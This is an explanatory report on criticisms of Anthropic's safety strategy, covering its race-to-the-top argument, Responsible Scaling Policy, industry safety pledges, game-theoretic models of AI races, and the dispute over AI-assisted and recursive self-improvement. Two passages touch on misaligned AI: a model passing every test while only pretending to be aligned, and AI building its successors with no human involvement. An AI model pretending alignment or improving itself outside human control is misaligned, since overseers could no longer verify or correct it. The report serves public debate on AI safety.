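# Criticisms of Anthropic's safety strategy and of AI companies' safety commitments

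## What is Anthropic's safety strategy, and what have AI companies promised?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its leaders believe that such models could bring enormous benefits but could also cause a catastrophe. The company expressed both views in the prospectus it issued in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handled it irresponsibly. Much of the criticism of Anthropic starts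 with the question of why people who believe this warning would build the technology.

### The founding and the case for building

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* reports that they had left OpenAI the month before. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had led OpenAI's safety team, and Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, they left after disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over how to develop and manage AI. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the founders say they wanted a new company that would put safety first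 from the start. OpenAI did not comment to Vox, so this is only the founders' account of the split.

Anthropic's founders set the company up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose in the 2021 incorporation document was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was therefore meant from the start to build AI itself, rather than to be a research institute that studied other companies' models from outside.

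Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Several founders had worked on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, and had then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. They concluded that very rapid progress was likely. They also thought nobody knew how to solve alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems reliably act as their developers intend.

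Anthropic then argued that safety research needs frontier models. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods behave as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from large models. Anthropic added that access to another company's model as a customer would not be enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its inner workings or retrain it.

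This is a good argument for giving safety researchers deep access to frontier models, but a weaker one for founding another company that sells such models. The case for a new company also depends on the claim that no existing lab would both provide that access and put safety first. Anthropic's founders had just left OpenAI, so they might be expected to believe something like this.

Anthropic acknowledged this risk in the same document, saying that it must avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". It also said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

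### What Anthropic said it would do if alignment proved very hard

*Core views* also contains a conditional promise, which critics have quoted against the company ever since. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

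Anthropic said that if evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to show that safety techniques could not prevent disaster and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous systems from being built. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, the same effort might go into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic said it would "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

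That is a strong commitment, but it is unclear what would trigger it. Anthropic named the failure of its own safety techniques as a key indicator but did not say how much failure would make it act. It also conceded that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes every test may be well aligned or may only be pretending to be. Anthropic hoped to tell the two apart through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, which it called a "big, risky bet". To decide whether the commitment applied, the company would therefore have to judge its own work using a tool it had not yet built.

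Dario Amodei renewed the promise in a shorter form in November 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he could find no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of why Anthropic would notice if that were false and then stop.

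### The race to the top

Anthropic needs to be near the frontier for research access. The argument for leading the frontier is different, and Amodei's essay develops it most fully.

Amodei argues that the probability of AI ending badly isn't fixed. It depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, what safeguards they install and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful company does the most good by changing how the others behave. He calls this the race to the top, in which visible good practice at one company pushes its rivals to copy it. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed analyses of the risks help the public oversee the industry.

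Amodei gives the most detail on how recruitment puts pressure on other companies. He writes that many candidates chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and mostly out of sight.

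A leading company has more influence on its rivals, because they compete with it most directly for staff and customers and so have the most reason to match what it does. But Amodei acknowledges "a real tension", because "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, that the company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record on the whole supports the strategy.

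Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been if the company had never existed. He agrees that Anthropic builds dangerous technology, so pointing this out does not refute him. A critic has to show that Anthropic adds more risk by speeding up AI development than it removes when other companies copy its safety practices. Amodei's evidence for that reduction, at least where recruits are concerned, is his own recollection of what happened after hiring conversations, and as Anthropic's chief executive he is not a fully impartial source.

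Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect exists and rather likes it, though he suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. His main objection is that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one towards better practice, and draws its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade if the best practice on offer is still "woefully inadequate", as he thinks it is. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could get some of the benefit without being first.

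Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Since September 2026 he has instead argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His November essay outlines a law to bring this about.

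### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A race to the top needs something that rivals can see and copy. The main candidate has been the safety framework, a company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023.

The RSP was built around if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a named dangerous capability, named safeguards will be in place. The standard example is biological weapons. The company first describes a threshold, such as a model that could give real help to a person with modest resources and expertise who wants to make such a weapon. It then tests its new models for that ability, and if one reaches the threshold, stricter safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic calls the safeguards for this threshold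 AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic switched these safeguards on for the relevant models in May 2025.

The format is attractive because it lets a company commit itself before it knows which dangers will arise, and delay each safeguard until it is needed. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the RSP, it listed what it had hoped to gain. Making safeguards a condition of launching a model would push staff to finish them quickly. Other companies would write similar policies, which might become industry standards or law. A model that crossed a threshold would give everyone a shared reason to act. Anthropic also hoped that governments would be ready to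 help by the time the required safeguards became too demanding for one company to manage alone.

It has proved difficult to tell whether the "if" condition is met. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It applied the safeguards anyway. The "then" part requires safeguards that may not be ready when they are needed. A promise to stop training or releasing models in that case is a pause commitment.

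Outsiders learn about much of this from system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models to cover tests, risks and safeguards. The framework describes what the company will do in general, and readers can look in a model's system card for evidence of whether the company did so for that model.

### The promises so far

The first joint promises came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their systems internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Anthropic published its RSP that September, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December.

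In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. A few days later, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was the strictest of the joint promises and, like the others, it was voluntary. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft.

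Anthropic counts this sequence as a success for the race to the top, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the RSP. OpenAI did so after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. By early 2026, California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks, so part of what was once voluntary is now required by law. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the RSP, separating what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry.

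The latest commitments came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary.

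### The critics

Critics of these strategies and promises want different things. Some want the race to end. Protesters have called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in The State of AI). Others would let development continue under stricter, enforceable promises. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by government penalties. A third group, whose prominent members include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objects that the emphasis on future catastrophe distracts from present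 harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the taking of other people's data. Some critics want less regulation and less talk of doom. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* describes those who see Amodei as a "doomer" trying to slow AI down and shut out the competition, and the investor David Sacks was among those who questioned his motives when he called for a slowdown.

These critics often draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found readings of Amodei's September essay that ranged from a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale to a proposal nowhere near strong enough. The first reading implies that Anthropic exaggerates the danger and the second that it understates what the danger requires, so answering one charge may well strengthen the other.

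## Why might competition wear down safety even among companies that want it?

According to the argument from competition, companies whose leaders all want to be careful can still end up careless, because each fears losing ground to a rival that hurries. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each party believes that its own interest lies in not cooperating. If they are right, appointing more conscientious executives would not be enough to prevent carelessness.

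### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this argument. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so each unit of safety sets a team back one unit in the race. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as hoped with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

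A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad for them as a disaster. Between companies, e can stand for the profits and influence that go to the winner rather than for hatred.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Its expected loss is ε/n, from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), which is the equilibrium, the point where no team gains by changing its safety level alone.

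Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, x, and for teams that know everyone's. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, because the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning would be no better than losing. All the formulas cap safety at 1.

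| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster if µ is small | Chance of disaster if µ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], for µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

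When µ = 1, the largest possible lead in skill is worth as much as dropping all precautions. With two teams at full enmity, the formulas then give a 50% chance of disaster if the teams know nothing about capabilities, and 67% if they know only their own capability or everyone's. With five teams, the chance is 80% if they know nothing and 83% otherwise. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk if they know nothing, and lowers it to 56% if they know only their own capability and to 42% if they know everyone's.

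In this model, less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. So does a larger µ, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

The odd result is that teams are safest when they don't know how close they are to their rivals, because teams that find themselves close together cut more corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later qualified this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, pointing out that rivals may also discover that they are far apart, and then compete less.

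All of these teams want to avoid disaster. Yet with two ignorant teams at µ = 1 and full enmity, each can expect a payoff of 1/4, half of what it could expect if both took full precautions. Neither team can prevent this loss by being careful alone.

### Two companies and one changed number

The same problem is easier to see with two companies that can each be careful or hurry. The two games below differ only in the payoff to a company that hurries while its rival is careful.

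| What the companies do | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 8 each | 8 each |
| Both hurry | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one is careful | 2 for the careful one, 9 for the other | 2 for the careful one, 7 for the other |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 8 if the rival is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival hurries. So both companies hurry and get 4 each, though both would prefer the 8 they would get if both were careful.

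In the second game, a company does best by matching its rival. If the rival is careful, the company gets 8 by being careful and 7 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, it gets 2 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. This is called an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, a good one where both companies are careful and a bad one where both hurry, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other. Askell and colleagues' general rule is to cooperate if the expected payoff from doing so is higher, given the probability p that the other side will cooperate too. Here, that means cooperating if 8p + 2(1 − p) > 7p + 4(1 − p), which holds when p is above two thirds. In the first game, p would have to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability.

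Suppose one company promises to be careful if the other is. In the second game, its rival has good reason to believe the promise, because the company would only lose by breaking it. The rival can therefore choose between 8 and 4, and picks 8. In the first game, the promise fails even if the rival believes it, because a rival that is sure the company will be careful can hurry and collect 9. If the company waits to see what the rival does, the company is the one tempted, because it gains a point by breaking its promise after the rival has been careful.

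Something other than the promise has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for hurrying while the other company is careful would turn the first game into the second. Without such a penalty, a company that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do accepts a payoff of 2 if they hurry. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

### What moves companies from one game to the other

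Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the example: more trust between companies (a higher p), a larger gain when both are careful (the 8), a larger loss when both rush (the 4), a smaller loss for a careful company whose rival rushes (the 2), and a smaller gain for that rival (the 9 or 7).

In the second game, raising the 2 to 3 lowers the trust required from two thirds to one half, while lowering the 2 to 0 raises it to 80%. Automated research may be pushing companies towards the higher requirement. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and makes podcasts about global risks, argues that a lab which pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but could fall several months behind if its rival's AI systems did all the research. 80,000 Hours also notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company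 relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them.

Other industries also reward speed without abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of pharmaceuticals, and think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Under the cooperation Askell and colleagues propose, companies could still compete on everything except a minimum level of care.

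Someone has to check that companies meet that minimum, because a company that can't see what its rival is doing has little reason to trust it. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes in which American industries regulated themselves. The nuclear operators' scheme generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties.

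Repeated interaction can also help, because companies that meet again and again can reward care and punish haste, which can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a laboratory version of the race responded to what their opponent had done before, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. These were individuals in a stylised game, so the result is weak evidence of how boards of directors decide. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI advances very fast, the race may be closer to a single round, with no later rounds in which to retaliate.

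### The objection that this is not a race

All of this assumes that winning is worth something. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects that a rival's efforts are no reason to hurry if you think misaligned AI would almost certainly kill you, since you would gain nothing by building it first.

Grace makes the point with a series of small games. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds weapons loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. If neither builds, both still get 0. A lone builder now expects −1 and its rival −10, and if both build, each expects −6. Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the other does, so adding the danger has turned a prisoner's dilemma into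 an assurance game.

With her payoffs, if the chance of destruction is below 45%, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Above 90%, each does better by not building. Between those figures, each should match the other. Grace says that she made the numbers up, so they are no guide to real AI, but the pattern is more informative. As the danger that companies perceive grows, their reasons to race weaken and finally disappear. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace makes the modest claim that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that builds on her work, applies the objection to Anthropic and OpenAI by name.

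Armstrong and colleagues already account for this objection. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, their model gives every firm, including the winner, a payoff of 0 after a disaster. Teams in the model cut corners because disaster is not certain and because they dislike losing. If teams don't care who wins (e = 0), those that know no team's capability, or every team's, choose total safety, though the formula for teams that know only their own still leaves some risk. So a company can take the danger entirely seriously and still race if it thinks it has a fair chance of survival and cares a good deal about who wins.

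Two other assumptions of the model are easier to attack: that somebody always builds the AI, and that a team willing to go slowly can always make it completely safe. If even the most careful team might well cause a disaster, staying out of the race becomes more attractive, but teams in the model don't have that option. The model also gives no value to a losing team's precautions. Grace tried a version in which half of each side's safety work also helps the other. With her chosen numbers, a player facing a reckless opponent did best by putting everything into safety, even though it was then certain to lose the race. Anthropic's hope for a race to the top depends on the same kind of spillover. If Grace's example holds, it supports publishing safety work but gives little support to staying in front.

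### Formal work from 2026

The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This contradicts the objection that companies won't race towards something they expect to hurt them.

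*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to supporting Grace. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose their speed at every moment and can stop completely. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

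The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with two cutoffs. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow to the speed of safety. The higher one, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up if it slows while its rival keeps racing.

- Below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game.
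- Above the higher cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm can gain by slowing for a while even if its rival does not.

In one example from the middle range, a leader facing a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races immediately. That tiny difference is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

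So Grace is right that enough danger can make restraint in a company's own interest. The low-risk range should worry critics more. There, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not even in a prisoner's dilemma, and the losses fall on outsiders, which the firms don't take into account. High danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may race forever.

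Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them. In the middle range, if the possible disaster rate also stays below the higher cutoff, pacing survives only when firms see each other's models soon enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lasting lead before anyone can respond. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other. Firms that can react may use the same information to enforce restraint. Trust matters as much as monitoring in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where every equilibrium ends in disaster if firms have little confidence that their rivals are rational.

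Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition raises the risk of catastrophe. He considers three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each lab spends on making models more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

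These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the commercial incentive to whatever strength would make the labs in his model race that fast. The model therefore can't show that labs are racing, only what a common rule might be worth if they are.

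## Has Anthropic sped up the race?

A model of a race can show why companies hurry, but not how much one company sped up the race by joining it. Critics say Anthropic has sped it up considerably. They point to its founders' work at OpenAI, its early assurances that it would not lead the field, and its current use of Claude to build better versions of Claude.

### The founders and GPT-3

Several of Anthropic's founders helped build GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) while at OpenAI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had about 175 billion. Big Technology describes GPT-3 as the seeds of ChatGPT and notes that some people see Amodei as its pioneer. The harshest critics argue that scaling up GPT so quickly, and then founding a company to compete with OpenAI, each lost the world more time than any later safety work could make up for.

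Some people defend early scaling as a way to avoid a "hardware overhang". Chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, so if developers hold back for years, somebody may later train a vastly larger model in a single jump, leaving society no time to adjust. Defenders argue that scaling early spreads the same progress over smaller steps. Critics answer that powerful AI is not inevitable, because governments can ban a new technology, especially before it makes money and people depend on it. Defenders doubt that any government could have stopped AI in today's economic and political conditions.

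Anthropic's founders helped to build GPT-3 while they were at OpenAI, which might have continued the work without them. Their role is therefore better evidence about their judgement than about whether the world would be safer without Anthropic.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed its peers, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most common benchmarks. It added that it did not believe model intelligence was "anywhere near its limits". The announcement surprised some of Anthropic's supporters, who had understood that the company would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward. They argued that Anthropic had either exaggerated Claude 3's performance or misled the people who expected it to hold back.

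The documented statements suggest an intention not to race ahead, but none is a promise. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than those of other organisations. He wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the previous winter, when ChatGPT appeared. After that, he said, Anthropic did a lot "to stay on the frontier".

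In a leaked pitch to investors, however, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This suggests that Anthropic intended to be in the lead.

The claim that Anthropic made a firm commitment comes from people's recollections of private conversations. Others reported that Dustin Moskovitz, one of the company's first investors, believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled leaving a long talk with Amodei in October 2022 with the understanding that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and might train the best models for its own research, but would release only second-best models and wait for someone else to move first. The early releases fitted this account, since Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4.

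One employee, however, said that before joining he never had the impression that Anthropic would avoid advancing the state of the art. He understood its strategy as advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research and thinking carefully about releases. Other employees said that holding back may once have been a priority in practice but was never a commitment.

These accounts can all be honest, because "staying on the frontier", "not pushing it" and "not releasing the best model first" are different policies that a listener could easily confuse. Branwen saw no contradiction with the investor pitch, because a company can be far ahead of new entrants, or keep its best model private, without releasing anything better than OpenAI does. Others doubted that "anyone" in the pitch excluded OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

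The evidence suggests that Anthropic gave some supporters a strong impression that it would hold back, but did not publicly promise to. Critics can still fairly complain about this, because the impression probably helped Anthropic attract money and staff from people who would have avoided a company they thought was racing. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made growth depend on safeguards but did not limit how Anthropic's models could compare with rivals' models, so the company was free to lead if it judged that safe. Several people who had followed Anthropic closely did not notice the change.

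Claude 3 is weak evidence that Anthropic sped up the race, however. GPT-4 was already a year old when Claude 3 was released. Claude 3 beat it only narrowly, except on a test of graduate-level science questions, and scored below an updated GPT-4 that OpenAI had released the previous November.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published an open letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, and in its full form they do this without human involvement. The signatories also accuse the company of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety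 pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories at the launch. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of CAIS, which Hendrycks directs. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development.

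Such a broad list shows how far Anthropic's reputation had fallen among people who agree on little else, but it is weaker evidence that the company has made the world more dangerous. Verdon presumably doesn't object to speed itself, and few of the prize-winners specialize in AI risk. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) also notes that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

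The physicist Max Tegmark, another signatory, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public, while "in private" they go full speed towards recursive self-improvement and boast to investors about it. But the boast was public, because Anthropic openly filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the company told investors of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which may give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

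Zvi Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he writes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. He adds that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic did warn investors that AI-assisted research could make capabilities grow faster than the company can develop safety measures for them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026).

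Amodei's reply, in his November essay, depends on a distinction that the signatories don't draw. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he separates using AI to assist research from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic uses AI to assist research. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and thinks today's AI can't yet do it.

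Amodei also announced that when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

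This reply answers part of the charge, since Anthropic has not told investors that it will remove people from the process and has accepted some delay. But a virtuous cycle becomes more valuable as Claude does more of the work, so Anthropic has a commercial incentive to move towards the line that Amodei says nobody should cross. A two-week wait slows that movement but doesn't set a point at which Anthropic would stop.

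### How much of its research does Claude do?

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mint writes that the share was "reportedly" more than 90% in September. The share of code is weak evidence of the pace of research, since a model may write thousands of routine lines while people make the few decisions that matter.

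A better measure is the share of research and development tasks that Claude "leads", meaning it does most of the work while people supervise. Anthropic put this at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, so an outside check would be useful. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a list of Anthropic's racing behaviour by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which includes this figure. Calvin also listed the company's custom chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary activities.

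Even so, Anthropic has reported that it found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. This can be true while Claude writes nearly all the code. Suppose coding takes 30% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 70% + 3% = 73% of the original time, so the team works about 1.4 times as fast. To double its speed, the team would have to halve the total time, which also includes choosing questions, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting the results.

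The finding therefore counts against the claim that a runaway loop has already begun. It is less reassuring about the future, because the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and gave this as one of his reasons for slowing down.

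### Would rivals have advanced anyway?

Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would have built similar models without it. The frontier labs are certainly close together. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The second half of 2026 fits his estimate. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra impressed users. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding ability.

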